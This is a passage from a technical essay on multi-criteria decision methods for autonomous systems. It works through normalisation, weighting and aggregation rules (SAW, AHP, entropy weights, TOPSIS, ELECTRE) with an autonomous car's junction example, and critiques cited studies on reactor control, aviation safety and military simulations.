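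Other relative rules can have the same fault. When swerving is added to the list, the vector rule gives accelerating 0.94 and maintaining speed 0.89, the same as min-max to two decimal places. Duplicates also affect its scores, because every alternative contributes to the sum of squares. With the original three actions, maintaining speed scores highest. If the planner lists six nearly identical ways of stopping instead of one, the delay column's sum of squares grows, each second of delay counts for less, and stopping scores highest. A planner that generates many slight variations of one manoeuvre could easily produce such a list.

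Wang and Rangaiah list rank reversal among the limitations of SAW, and their own example, which uses division by the maximum, can illustrate it. Alternative A3 leads A4 by 0.839 to 0.829. Suppose someone adds a fifth alternative that scores 1,000 on the second criterion, where the previous best was 700, but does badly on the other two, with values of 0.3 and 20. It comes last with 0.47, but A4 now leads A3 by 0.772 to 0.768. The reversal comes from the normalisation rather than the weighted sum, because values on the second criterion are now divided by 1,000 instead of 700.

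### What fixed anchors prevent, and what they cost

With fixed anchors, an action's score depends only on its own raw values and on constants the designer has set. Adding a swerve therefore doesn't change the scores of the other three actions, and 1 in 10,000 is still worth 3 seconds. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) describes R-TOPSIS, a variant of a distance-based method that also uses fixed anchors. R-TOPSIS requires a predefined range for each criterion and normalises with the ends of that range instead of the extremes in the matrix.

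The raw measurements must not depend on the list of alternatives either. Delay is measured from the fastest alternative, so a new option one second quicker than accelerating would add a second to every existing delay. With a straight-line utility, this would lower each existing score by 0.02 and keep the order the same, but a curved utility would lower some scores more than others and could reverse the order of two actions with close scores. Measuring every delay against a fixed reference, such as the time needed to cross an empty junction at the speed limit, removes the problem.

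Fixed anchors require the designer to know in advance what values the system will meet. If a risk lies beyond its anchor, clipping (the cut-off at 0 described in the previous section) can make the car choose the more dangerous action. Suppose the truck skids and the car has only two options. Braking hard has a collision probability of 20 in 10,000 and a delay of 6 seconds, while steering onto the verge has a collision probability of 300 in 10,000 and a delay of 1 second. Clipping sets both safety utilities to 0, so braking scores 0.28 and the verge scores 0.38. The car therefore chooses the verge, taking 15 times the collision risk to save 5 seconds. Without clipping, braking scores −0.32 and the verge −17.02, so the car brakes.

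If the designer widens the safety anchor from 10 to 40 in 10,000 so that swerving fits on the scale, but leaves the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is worth only 0.75 seconds instead of 3. The car then accelerates at every junction of this kind, whether or not swerving is possible. To keep the rate at 3 seconds, the designer would have to change the weights to about 0.86 and 0.14. A fixed scale keeps the car's priorities consistent, but a mistake in setting the scale can also carry over from one decision to the next.

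### Probabilities that differ by factors of ten

Collision probabilities can span several orders of magnitude. On the linear safety scale, probabilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in 10,000 have utilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. These utilities are close together, so a designer may prefer a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold reduction in risk raises the utility by the same amount.

Take 10 in 10,000 as the probability with utility 0 and 0.01 in 10,000 as the probability with utility 1. There are three factors of ten between them, so each is worth a third of the scale. If the delay scale and the weights stay the same, the scores are:

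| Alternative | Linear safety utility | Score | Logarithmic safety utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.60 | 0.760 | 0.13 | 0.480 |
| Maintain speed | 0.90 | 0.880 | 0.33 | 0.540 |
| Stop | 0.99 | 0.754 | 0.67 | 0.560 |

The car now stops. On this scale, a tenfold reduction in risk counts as much as saving 10 seconds, and stopping reduces risk tenfold but takes only 9 seconds longer than maintaining speed.

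But reducing risk by the same ratio can prevent very different numbers of collisions. Reducing the risk from 10 to 1 in 10,000 prevents 9 collisions in 10,000 turns. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 in 10,000 prevents 9 collisions in a million turns. On the logarithmic scale, both reductions are worth 10 seconds per turn. If all the collisions are equally serious, the first reduction does a hundred times as much good, and only the linear scale reflects this. A designer who thinks the car should wait longer to avoid small risks can raise the weight on safety and keep the scale linear.

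A logarithmic scale also cannot represent a probability of zero, so the designer has to set a lower limit. Below that limit, either the utility rises above 1 or the program caps it at 1 and ignores further improvements in safety. *A VIKOR and TOPSIS focused reanalysis of the MADM methods* (2020), which rebuilds several multi-criteria methods around logarithmic normalisation, claims that this normalisation gives more stable results. Stability would not show that the scale suits collision risks, because a ranking can be stable even when the scale values those risks wrongly. Logarithms are more useful for displaying risks on a chart, or for describing an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

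### Taking anchors from a reactor's safety limits

Some systems have published limits that can serve as anchors. *Development of a First-of-a-Kind Deterministic Decision-Making Tool for Supervisory Control System* (Cetiner, Kisner and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for choosing control actions at an advanced nuclear reactor cooled by liquid metal. When equipment fails, the supervisory system compares several recovery plans and selects one. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down if a variable crosses a value called a trip setpoint, and the supervisory system is meant to keep the plant from reaching that point.

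Cetiner and colleagues describe each variable by its position between the lowest and highest values it may take. For variables that can trigger a shutdown, these limits come from the trip setpoints in the plant's technical specifications. For example, the limits for the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor are 453.3 and 483.3 °C. The temperature is normally 468.3 °C, halfway between them, and has a narrower operating band from 463.3 to 473.3 °C.

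The position itself is not a utility, because the coolant can be too cold as well as too hot. A bell-shaped curve converts it into one. The curve reaches 1 at the midpoint, crosses zero at the edges of the operating band and is negative beyond them. In the worked example, for a band that covers the middle third of the range, the formula is:

utility = 2.171 × exp(−(x − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.15²)) − 1.171

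Here x is the position between the anchors. The outlet temperature has a band of the same relative width, so the formula gives these values for it:

| Outlet temperature | Position | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 468.3 °C (normal) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 470.3 °C | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 473.3 °C (edge of operating band) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 478.3 °C | 0.83 | −0.99 |
| 483.3 °C (upper anchor) | 1.00 | −1.16 |

The trip setpoints fix the ends of the scale, and the operating band determines where a reward turns into a penalty. Different variables can have different bands. The scale for the sodium level in the primary cooling loop runs from 9 to 15 metres and the band from 10 to 14 metres, so the level can move through two thirds of its range without a penalty.

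Before comparing the plans, the system simulates each one and discards any that would cross a trip setpoint. It scores the rest on the worst value each variable reaches before the plant settles. This screening matters because the utility curve alone would not keep the plant away from a shutdown. Cetiner and colleagues describe utilities that run from minus infinity to 1, but the curve in the example never falls below −1.17. With nine equally weighted variables, a plan that held eight at their ideal values and took the ninth to its setpoint would have an average utility of 0.76, higher than a plan that kept all nine at 0.7.

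Negative utilities can also make a plan rank higher because it is more likely to fail. The method multiplies each plan's weighted sum by its likelihood of success, which makes sense as long as the sum is positive. But if two plans both have a sum of −0.5, the one with a 90% likelihood of success gets −0.45 and the one with 50% gets −0.25.

The 2015 report describes unfinished work. All the weights were identical, the anchors for neutron flux were undecided, and the simulation for demonstrating the method was still being developed. The report supports using safety limits as anchors as a workable design idea, but it does not show that controlling a reactor this way leads to better decisions.

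*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that advises reactor operators. The system ranks control options by safety margin alone, so it needs no common scale. The paper leaves component reliability and economic factors for later work. In a simulated loss of coolant flow, the system's recommendations kept the peak fuel temperature below the safety criterion, provided that the accident resembled those in its training data.

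A car's designer could set anchors in a similar way. The safety scale might end at the highest collision probability that the operator permits for a single manoeuvre, and the delay scale at the longest wait that passengers accept. But roads have no equivalent of a trip setpoint for collision probability, so somebody has to choose the limit. The designer also has to calculate the exchange rate implied by the anchors and weights, and test the scale on emergencies where every option lies beyond an anchor. A utility of 0 at the permitted limit does not by itself exclude an action. For example, on the junction's scale, an action with a collision probability of 10 in 10,000 and no delay still scores 0.4.

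### Studies that compare the rules

*Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach* (2025) cites studies in which the choice of rule affected between 20% and 40% of final rankings in real applications. It also cites a survey that found 31 normalisation methods, and a synthesis of 19 comparative studies, none of which tested every normalisation method with every common decision method. The 20–40% figure covers many kinds of problem, so it is not an estimate of how often a car would choose a different manoeuvre.

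Researchers have tested the rules on real and artificial problems. Wątróbski and colleagues mention a study of ship layouts that compared linear, vector, min-max and logarithmic normalisation under three decision methods, including the weighted sum. They also mention research on choosing suppliers that compared four rules under SAW. Chakraborty and Yeh also compared four rules under SAW, and measured how consistent the rankings and overall scores were. In simulations of this kind with varying numbers of alternatives, vector normalisation and division by the maximum were the most consistent.

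Consistency is a limited test because rules can agree with one another and share the same fault. At the junction, min-max and the vector rule both rank maintaining speed first when there are three options, and both rank accelerating first when swerving is added. A study would need an independent standard, such as the exchange rate that the decision-makers accept, to find out which rule is right.

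### Ranking a fixed list

Relative scales are easier to defend when the list is complete and the aim is to decide what to deal with first. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, from a project with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. The researchers used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding commands that could lead to losses, such as an aerodrome telling an aircraft with a nearly empty battery to hold for too long. They found 318 of these unsafe control actions, too many to tackle at once.

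Experts rated each action on five criteria. Four of them, including criticality and the difficulty of detection, had scores from 1 to 3, and likelihood was either 0 or 1. El Badaoui and colleagues normalised the scores with min-max and added them without weights, so a higher total meant a more urgent problem. Their illustration has three actions:

| Action | Raw scores | Min-max total | Total with fixed anchors |
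|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 | 3, 3, 2, 3, 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.2.1 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2.1.1 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The last column is recalculated using the ends of the experts' scales as anchors. The second score in each row is criticality. None of the three actions scored 1 on it, so min-max turned a rating of 2 (moderate risk) into 0. With fixed anchors, that rating becomes 0.5 and the first two actions no longer tie. Adding a fourth action with a criticality of 1 would also have broken the tie under min-max, even though it would have added no information about the first two.

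El Badaoui and colleagues also tested how stable the ranking was by varying each score at random by up to 10% in 1,000 simulations. They then used a matrix with five priority levels to combine the result with the severity of the possible losses and the influence of whoever issued the command. In the full analysis, they classed 110 actions as high priority.

The axes of this matrix also adapt to the largest values in the data, so the full set is scaled differently from the ten actions in the published illustration. El Badaoui and colleagues defend this "dynamic scaling" as a way to put each action at the appropriate priority level within its dataset. The argument has some merit for a team with limited time, which needs to know where to start and would learn little from a matrix that put most actions in the same cell. People also review the list before anyone acts on it, so they can notice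 when an odd value has distorted the scale. But the ranking becomes harder to use when the list grows, because a newly discovered action could move an old one to a different level even if the old one had not changed.

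## What the weights mean and where they come from

The junction example has weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for delay, with no explanation of where they come from. Designers can ask people for weights or calculate them from the data. Either way, a weight can be interpreted only once its criterion has anchors.

### Why "six times as important" is incomplete

If a designer decides that safety is six times as important as delay, the weights are 6/7 and 1/7, or about 0.86 and 0.14. What the car then does depends on where the safety scale ends. The table below keeps the delay anchors at 0 and 20 seconds and changes only the collision probability that gets utility 0:

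| Collision probability with utility 0 | Worth of 1 in 10,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10,000 | 12 s | Stop |
| 40 in 10,000 | 3 s | Maintain speed |
| 200 in 10,000 | 0.6 s | Accelerate |

A criterion's weight is the value of moving it from its worst anchor to its best while everything else stays the same. When the safety scale ends at 200 in 10,000 instead of 10 in 10,000, that move is twenty times as large, so safety needs a much larger weight. Someone who says that safety matters more than delay is probably comparing a crash with a late arrival, but the car at the junction has to compare small changes in the probability of a crash with a few seconds of delay.

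### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the designer compares the ranges directly. She starts from an imaginary action that is as bad as the anchors allow, with a collision probability of 10 in 10,000 and a delay of 20 seconds. She then picks the one criterion she would most want to move to its best value. If she would remove the risk, that swing gets 100 points. If the other swing, from 20 seconds of delay to none, is worth two thirds as much to her, it gets 67 points. Dividing each number by the total of 167 gives the weights of 0.6 for risk and 0.4 for delay.

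The designer can add further criteria in the same way. If the swing from a very rough ride to a smooth one is worth 20 points, the weights become 0.53 for safety, 0.36 for delay and 0.11 for comfort. Safety and delay keep the same ratio, so reducing the collision probability by 1 in 10,000 is still worth 3 seconds of delay. She can also check the weights by converting them into this exchange rate. If she finds that she would wait 8 seconds for the same reduction, the original two weights should have been 0.8 and 0.2.

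People often fail to take ranges into account unless the question requires it. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges in an experiment and found that people did not adjust their judgements of importance enough. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that weights responded more to the range when people had to trade one criterion off against another than when they rated importance directly.

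If a designer widens the junction's safety scale from 10 in 10,000 to 40 in 10,000, the ratio of the weights must quadruple to keep the value of safety at 3 seconds per 1 in 10,000. If the designer only doubles the ratio, that value falls to 1.5 seconds.

### Comparing criteria in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time. Wohlrab and Garlan (2021), in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, propose it for software that changes its own behaviour as conditions change. They note that other researchers have used swing weights for security requirements but consider AHP more precise.

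Each person describes how strongly she prefers one criterion to another, and the method converts her words into a number from 1 (equally preferred) to 9 (extremely preferred). In an example about planning a robot's missions, safety is very strongly preferred to speed and extremely preferred to low energy consumption, while speed and energy are equal:

| | Safety | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
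| Safety | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Speed | 1/7 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy | 1/9 | 1 | 1 |

The weights come from the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that fits the comparisons as a whole. With three criteria, a shortcut gives the same answer. Multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root gives 3.98, 0.52 and 0.48, and dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

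The comparisons in this table are slightly inconsistent. If safety counts 7 times as much as speed, and speed counts the same as energy, safety should count 7 times as much as energy, not 9. AHP measures this inconsistency with the table's principal eigenvalue, λ. For *n* criteria, λ equals *n* if the comparisons are perfectly consistent and is larger if they are not. The consistency index is (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1). Dividing it by the average index of randomly filled tables, which is 0.58 for three criteria, gives the consistency ratio. Saaty accepts ratios up to 0.10. Here λ is about 3.01 and the ratio is 0.01, so the table is acceptable. If the person had rated safety and energy as equal without changing her other two answers, the ratio would be 0.38, and she would have to revise her comparisons.

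Consistent answers can still give the wrong weights, because the questions don't include the range of each criterion. With only two criteria, as at the junction, there is only one comparison, so the answers always pass the consistency check. The verbal scale also limits the ratio between two weights to 9. If the safety scale ended at 200 in 10,000, even an "extreme" preference for safety would make a risk of 1 in 10,000 worth only 0.9 seconds, and the car would accelerate.

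Wohlrab and Garlan also want several stakeholders to agree on the weights. They measure agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when everyone ranks the criteria in the same order. If agreement is too low, the participants exchange reasons anonymously over several rounds, and the program averages their final weights. But people can rank the criteria identically and still want different actions. At the junction, an operator who gives safety a weight of 0.55 and an engineer who gives it 0.9 both rank it first, so the coefficient is 1. The operator's weights still make the car maintain its speed, while the engineer's make it stop. Wohlrab and Garlan also worry that participants may exaggerate their ratings to offset those of others. Their paper outlines a case study to test the method but reports no results.

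### Adding collisions to watt-hours

Wohlrab and Garlan use the robot's weights in this formula, which the system is supposed to maximise:

U = 0.8 × safety + 0.1 × duration + 0.1 × energy

Safety is defined as the expected number of collisions, duration as the number of time steps, and energy as the watt-hours consumed. Lower values are better for all three, so maximising U would favour actions that cause more collisions, take longer and use more power.

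Minimising the sum instead would correct the direction, but the criteria would still be in different units. One expected collision would add as much to the total as 8 time steps or 8 watt-hours. Suppose one mission plan takes 300 time steps with a 1% chance of a collision, and another takes 290 with a certain collision. If both use 50 watt-hours, their totals are 35.0 and 34.8, so the robot would choose the second plan, despite its certain collision. The result also depends on the length of a time step. If a step lasted a minute instead of a second, the same weights of 0.8 and 0.1 would make a collision equivalent to 8 minutes instead of 8 seconds.

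Converting each quantity into a utility would make the addition meaningful. If the safety scale ran from 0 to 0.1 expected collisions and the duration scale from 200 to 600 time steps, the same weights would make one collision equivalent to 32,000 time steps. Wohlrab and Garlan suggest S-shaped functions that mark which values are good enough and which are insufficient, but they leave the method for finding those thresholds to later work. The thresholds should come before the pairwise comparisons, since people cannot sensibly compare safety with speed until they know the range of each.

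### Weights calculated from the options

Entropy weighting takes the weights from the decision matrix without asking anyone. It gives more weight to criteria on which the alternatives differ more. For *m* alternatives with utilities u₁ to uₘ on a criterion, the steps are:

pᵢ = uᵢ / (u₁ + … + uₘ)

e = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ) / ln m

weight = (1 − e) / (sum of 1 − e over all criteria)

The entropy e is 1 when all alternatives have the same utility and falls as their utilities become more unequal. At the junction, the safety utilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99 give an entropy of 0.981, and the delay utilities of 1.00, 0.85 and 0.40 give 0.942. Safety therefore gets a weight of 0.25 and delay 0.75. Accelerating now scores 0.90, maintaining speed 0.86 and stopping 0.55, so the car accelerates.

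Multiplying every utility on a criterion by a constant doesn't change the shares pᵢ, so these weights don't depend on how serious a collision is. They would be the same if the car were turning in front of an empty cardboard box instead of a truck, as long as the probabilities and delays were the same.

A criterion on which the options barely differ shouldn't determine the choice, but that doesn't require a smaller weight. In a weighted sum with fixed anchors, similar utilities already add similar amounts to every total, so entropy weighting reduces the criterion's influence a second time.

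It also makes the scores depend on the list of alternatives again, even with fixed anchors. Adding the swerve from the previous section, whose safety utility is 0 after the cut-off, greatly increases the spread on safety. The weight on safety rises from 0.25 to 0.86, and the car stops instead of accelerating, although nothing about those two actions has changed. The calculation is more useful for finding which columns separate the options, and so which measurements are worth making more precise.

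### Ethical weights without a human judge

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose a related method for military simulations, which can run through far more situations than a commander could judge. People design the ethical measures beforehand, the program sets the weights during the simulations, and people choose among the final options afterwards. They add that an autonomous system could use the method in its own simulations, for example before deciding whether to fire at a target.

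The simulation tests each course of action in many situations and records its utility on every attribute. The program then calculates the mean and variance of these utilities, using the means for the final score and the variances for the weights. For each attribute, it calculates each course of action's share of the total variance and sets the weight in proportion to the entropy of those shares.

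Their example compares two scenarios to find out in which it is more favourable to use an autonomous weapon. They drew 1,200 samples from a distribution as a substitute for simulation results:

| | Force protection, mean (variance) | Proportionality, mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

Force protection stands for military advantage and proportionality for the ethical side of the decision. The entropy method gives them weights of 0.54 and 0.46, and scenario 1 leads by 9.94 to 8.92. A second version gives more weight to attributes whose variance share differs more from the share an expert expected. It gives force protection 0.07 and proportionality 0.93, which puts scenario 2 ahead by 9.86 to 4.77. A third version gives each attribute 0.5, as it always does when there are only two.

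The first formula gives the most weight to an attribute whose variance is similar for every course of action, because equal shares have the highest entropy. Akay and colleagues want such an attribute to count for less. Using 1 minus the entropy, as in the junction calculation, would match their aim. It would give weights of 0.38 and 0.62, and scenario 2 would lead by 9.25 to 8.15. The problem with the second version is that the expert's numbers describe how the variance of one attribute divides between the scenarios, not how much the attribute matters. An expert who predicted the shares for proportionality exactly would reduce its weight to zero.

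It is also troubling that the weights depend on how variation is distributed and not on how serious the harm is. Akay and colleagues write that casualties should get less weight if they remain high in all scenarios, because their variance is then low. If the commander decided that each casualty was twice as bad as before and doubled the utilities to reflect this, every variance would quadruple, but the shares and the weights would stay the same.

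Akay and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They cite Chen's point that entropy weights need not reflect importance, and assume that the decision-maker has already expressed importance through the range of each utility. If so, adding the utilities without further weights would reflect her judgement, and the variance weights would distort it. But they also define every utility as running from 0 to 1, so a more important attribute can't have a wider range. The means of 4 to 15 in their example don't fit that definition.

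### How wrong the weights can be

Weights that come from human judgement are never exact, so a designer needs to know how far they can move before the car chooses a different action. If *w* is the weight on safety and 1 − *w* the weight on delay, the junction scores with fixed anchors are:

Accelerate: 1 − 0.40*w*

Maintain speed: 0.85 + 0.05*w*

Stop: 0.40 + 0.59*w*

Maintaining speed ranks first for any safety weight *w* between 0.33, where it ties with accelerating, and 0.83, where it ties with stopping. This range is its weight-stability interval. At another junction the interval might be much narrower, so the test has to cover many situations.

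The width of the interval also depends on the anchors. If the safety scale ended at 40 in 10,000, maintaining speed would score highest for weights between 0.67 and 0.95, which is 29% of all possible weights instead of 50%. In both cases, it scores highest when 1 in 10,000 is worth between 1 and 10 seconds, so stating the interval as an exchange rate avoids this dependence on the anchors.

With more criteria, a designer can vary one weight at a time and keep the others in proportion, but this misses cases where two weights are wrong at once. The designer can also draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each alternative ranks first. These counts depend on the anchors in the same way, and also on which criteria the designer included.

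### When the utilities are uncertain

The utilities may be uncertain as well. Suppose the car knows only a range for each safety utility, while the delays and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are fixed. Putting the ends of each range into the formula gives a range for the total:

| Alternative | Safety utility | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| Maintain speed | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
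| Stop | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.74 to 0.76 |

Maintaining speed is certain to score higher than stopping, because its lowest possible score is above stopping's highest. It is not certain to score higher than accelerating, since their ranges overlap between 0.82 and 0.88. Increasing the weight on safety cannot make maintaining speed certain to beat accelerating, because both actions might have a safety utility of 0.80. Accelerating would then score higher overall because of its better delay score, for any safety weight below 1.

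The overlap may still exaggerate the doubt, because it doesn't account for any relation between the two errors. If the uncertainty is about how wet the road is, both manoeuvres are more dangerous than estimated or both are less, so the two low scores go together and so do the two high ones. Maintaining speed then scores higher in both the bad case (0.82 to 0.64) and the good one (0.91 to 0.88). If the uncertainty is about the truck's speed, the errors can go in opposite directions. A slow truck gives the car more time to turn ahead of it but might still be in the way if the car maintains its speed. Accelerating could then score higher, 0.88 to 0.82, so it would be worth measuring the truck's speed more accurately.

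### Choosing an airport in an emergency

Djartov's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications*, examines how to choose an alternate airport after an engine failure, a medical emergency or some other problem in flight, when there is no time to ask anyone for weights. The work contributes to a pilot-advisory system at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In an earlier survey, 46 pilots ranked three airports in each of up to twelve scenarios, and in some scenarios they disagreed about which was best. A model trained on scenarios labelled from their answers picked the right airport a little under 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guesses.

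Djartov therefore wrote a scoring function to label a large number of simulated emergencies, and trained models to reproduce its rankings quickly. He discourages weights because they are hard to derive and even harder to justify. His function sorts the factors into a safety group, such as visibility, crosswind and fuel reserve, and a preference group of distances, such as the distance to the original destination. Most safety factors have a soft and a hard threshold, which for crosswind are 10 and 38 knots. The function adds up how far an airport exceeds the soft thresholds, puts each group's total on a scale from 0 to 1 with min-max scaling, and adds one point for every hard threshold broken. The airport with the lowest total ranks first.

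| Airport | Safety penalty | Hard thresholds broken | Distance penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0 | 0.778 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 4 | 0.000 | 5.000 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

(By the stated thresholds, airport 2 breaks five limits instead of four, so its total should be 6, but it comes last either way.) Airport 1 wins although its visibility, cloud ceiling, crosswind and fuel reserve all miss their soft thresholds, while airport 3 meets every one. Djartov regards the soft zone as safe enough, though it requires more attention from the pilots. The function still contains weights, because adding the two groups gives them equal weight. Giving the safety group 8% more weight would put airport 3 first, so the equal weighting needs the same justification as any other.

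For the test, Djartov simulated an Airbus A321 choosing among the five nearest airports. He took winds from historical weather data and produced four datasets of 250,000 scenarios each, with increasing errors in the forecasts. He played the part of the expert panel himself, with advice from pilots and colleagues. The models included a fitted weighted sum, two sets of decision trees and a small neural network. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they picked the airport that the function ranked first:

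| Model | No forecast error | Medium error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 74% | 59% |
| 20 shallow decision trees | 76% | 60% |
| 5,000 deeper decision trees | 91% | 73% |
| Neural network | 79% | 66% |

On the medium dataset, which Djartov considers the most realistic, the weighted sum nearly matched the small set of trees but fell well behind the large set. It probably fell behind because it gives each factor one constant weight and so cannot reproduce a threshold beyond which better visibility adds nothing to an airport's score. When he trained the models to rank all five airports rather than pick one, the neural network did best. These percentages measure agreement with his own scoring function, so they do not show whether pilots would have chosen the same airports or landed more safely there.

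The fitted weights are also a poor guide to importance. In the ranking test, the aircraft's altitude was the weighted sum's most important factor according to the fitted weights, but it cannot affect the order because it is the same for every airport in a scenario. Where criteria interact, a single weight is not enough to describe a criterion's importance, so a later section introduces Shapley importance.

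Djartov did use weights to compare the models themselves. He rated six models on six criteria and tried 10,000 random sets of weights. The neural network won in 90% of the trials, but this result is less robust than it looks, because the network had the best value on four criteria that were all calculated from the same measure of ranking quality. If the random weights treated the criteria alike, those four received two thirds of the total weight on average. The other two criteria, interpretability and practicality, were his own ratings. Djartov recommended that designers seriously consider a different model, a set of 20 simple rules that people can read, although it won only about 2% of the trials.

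## Other ways of combining the criteria

Two cars with the same utilities and weights can choose different actions if they combine these numbers differently. The main alternatives to adding are multiplying the utilities, measuring how far each option is from an ideal one, and comparing the options in pairs.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The weighted product, which Wang and Rangaiah trace to a 1969 book by Miller and Starr, raises each utility to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

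P(a) = u₁(a)^w₁ × u₂(a)^w₂ × … × uₙ(a)^wₙ

At the junction, accelerating scores 0.60^0.6 × 1.00^0.4 = 0.74, maintaining speed scores 0.88, and stopping scores 0.69. The car therefore maintains its speed, as it does under SAW.

The two methods can rank actions differently when one action's utilities are very uneven. Suppose the weights are equal, one action has utilities of 0.1 for safety and 1.0 for delay, and another has 0.5 for both. The uneven action scores higher under the sum, by 0.55 to 0.50, but the balanced one scores higher under the product, by 0.50 to 0.32. On the junction's scales, the uneven action has a collision probability of 9 in 10,000 and no delay, while the balanced one has a collision probability of 5 in 10,000 and a delay of 10 seconds.

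Wang and Rangaiah consider the product well suited to risk-averse applications, because a low value on one criterion pulls the whole score down. But this happens with every criterion, not only safety. If the uneven action had no collision risk and a delay of 18 seconds, the scores would be the same as before, and the product would rank the more dangerous action higher because its delay is shorter.

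The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities, so the method gives the same ranking as SAW with each utility replaced by its logarithm. Halving a utility therefore lowers the sum by the same amount whether it falls from 1.0 to 0.5 or from 0.02 to 0.01. In SAW, avoiding a risk of 1 in 10,000 is always worth 3 seconds of delay. In the product, it is worth 3 seconds times the delay utility divided by the safety utility, which is 5 seconds near the values for accelerating and 1.2 seconds near those for stopping.

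If an action has a utility of 0 on any criterion, its whole product is 0, whatever its other scores are. The worst end of every scale therefore becomes a hard limit, even if the designer didn't intend one. If the wait at the line reached 20 seconds, stopping would score 0. The car would then accelerate even with a collision probability of 9.9 in 10,000, because accelerating would score 0.06. Under SAW the car would still stop, since stopping would score 0.59 and accelerating 0.41.

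Programmers can avoid zeros by replacing them with a small positive number, but the choice of number can change the decision. With 0.01 in place of the zero, stopping scores 0.16 and the car stops. With 0.0001, stopping scores 0.025 and the car accelerates. Without this replacement, if there are only two options and neither dominates the other, min-max normalisation makes both products 0, so the method cannot choose between them.

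### Distance from an ideal option

TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, dates from a 1981 book by Hwang and Yoon. It treats the weighted utilities of each option as coordinates. From the best value in each column it constructs an imaginary ideal option, and from the worst values an imaginary worst option. If d⁺ is an option's straight-line distance from the ideal and d⁻ its distance from the worst, its closeness is:

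C(a) = d⁻(a) / (d⁺(a) + d⁻(a))

The original method uses vector normalisation. The table below uses the fixed-anchor utilities instead, so that only the way of combining them differs:

| Alternative | Weighted safety | Weighted delay | SAW | Weighted product | TOPSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Maintain speed | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
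| Stop | 0.594 | 0.160 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The ideal option here is as safe as stopping and as quick as accelerating. Maintaining speed is 0.08 away from it, while the other two are about 0.24 away. All three methods rank maintaining speed first. Their scores are not comparable across columns, so the 0.76 in the TOPSIS column doesn't mean that the choice is less certain under that method.

Wang and Rangaiah warn that TOPSIS may penalise a large shortfall on one criterion too heavily because it squares the differences. This doesn't happen with only two options and two criteria, because TOPSIS then always agrees with SAW. In the earlier example, TOPSIS prefers the uneven action to the balanced one by 0.56 to 0.44.

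TOPSIS can reverse the order of two options even when the utilities have fixed anchors, because the ideal and worst points still come from the list of options. If the planner adds the swerve from the earlier example, whose safety utility is 0, the worst point moves to a much lower safety value. This raises the score of stopping from 0.49 to 0.71 but that of accelerating only from 0.51 to 0.65, so stopping overtakes accelerating, although maintaining speed stays first. R-TOPSIS, the variant with predefined ranges, avoids this by fixing the ideal and worst points too.

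### Comparing options in pairs

Outranking methods test whether the case for ranking one option at least as high as another is strong enough. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) describes them as non-compensatory, meaning that advantages on other criteria cannot offset a serious drawback on one.

The oldest family is ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice expressing reality", which Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s. Its concordance index, as *Optimization by Hybridization of a Genetic Algorithm with the PROMOTHEE Method* (2020) defines it, is the total weight of the criteria on which one option is at least as good as the other:

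c(a, b) = sum of wⱼ over the criteria where uⱼ(a) ≥ uⱼ(b)

At the junction, stopping has a concordance of 0.6 against each of the other actions, because it is the safest and safety has a weight of 0.6. Choosing by concordance alone would always select the safest action, even if it were only slightly safer and took an hour. ELECTRE therefore also requires that the first option not be too much worse than the other on any criterion.

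Suppose the designer requires a concordance of at least 0.6 and allows a utility shortfall of at most 0.4. Stopping then outranks neither of the other actions, because its delay utility is 0.45 below that of maintaining speed and 0.60 below that of accelerating. Maintaining speed outranks accelerating, since it is safer and only 0.15 worse on delay, but it doesn't outrank stopping, because its concordance over stopping is only 0.4. The method therefore rules out accelerating and leaves the other two actions incomparable. A committee could discuss these two further, but a car needs another rule to choose between them.

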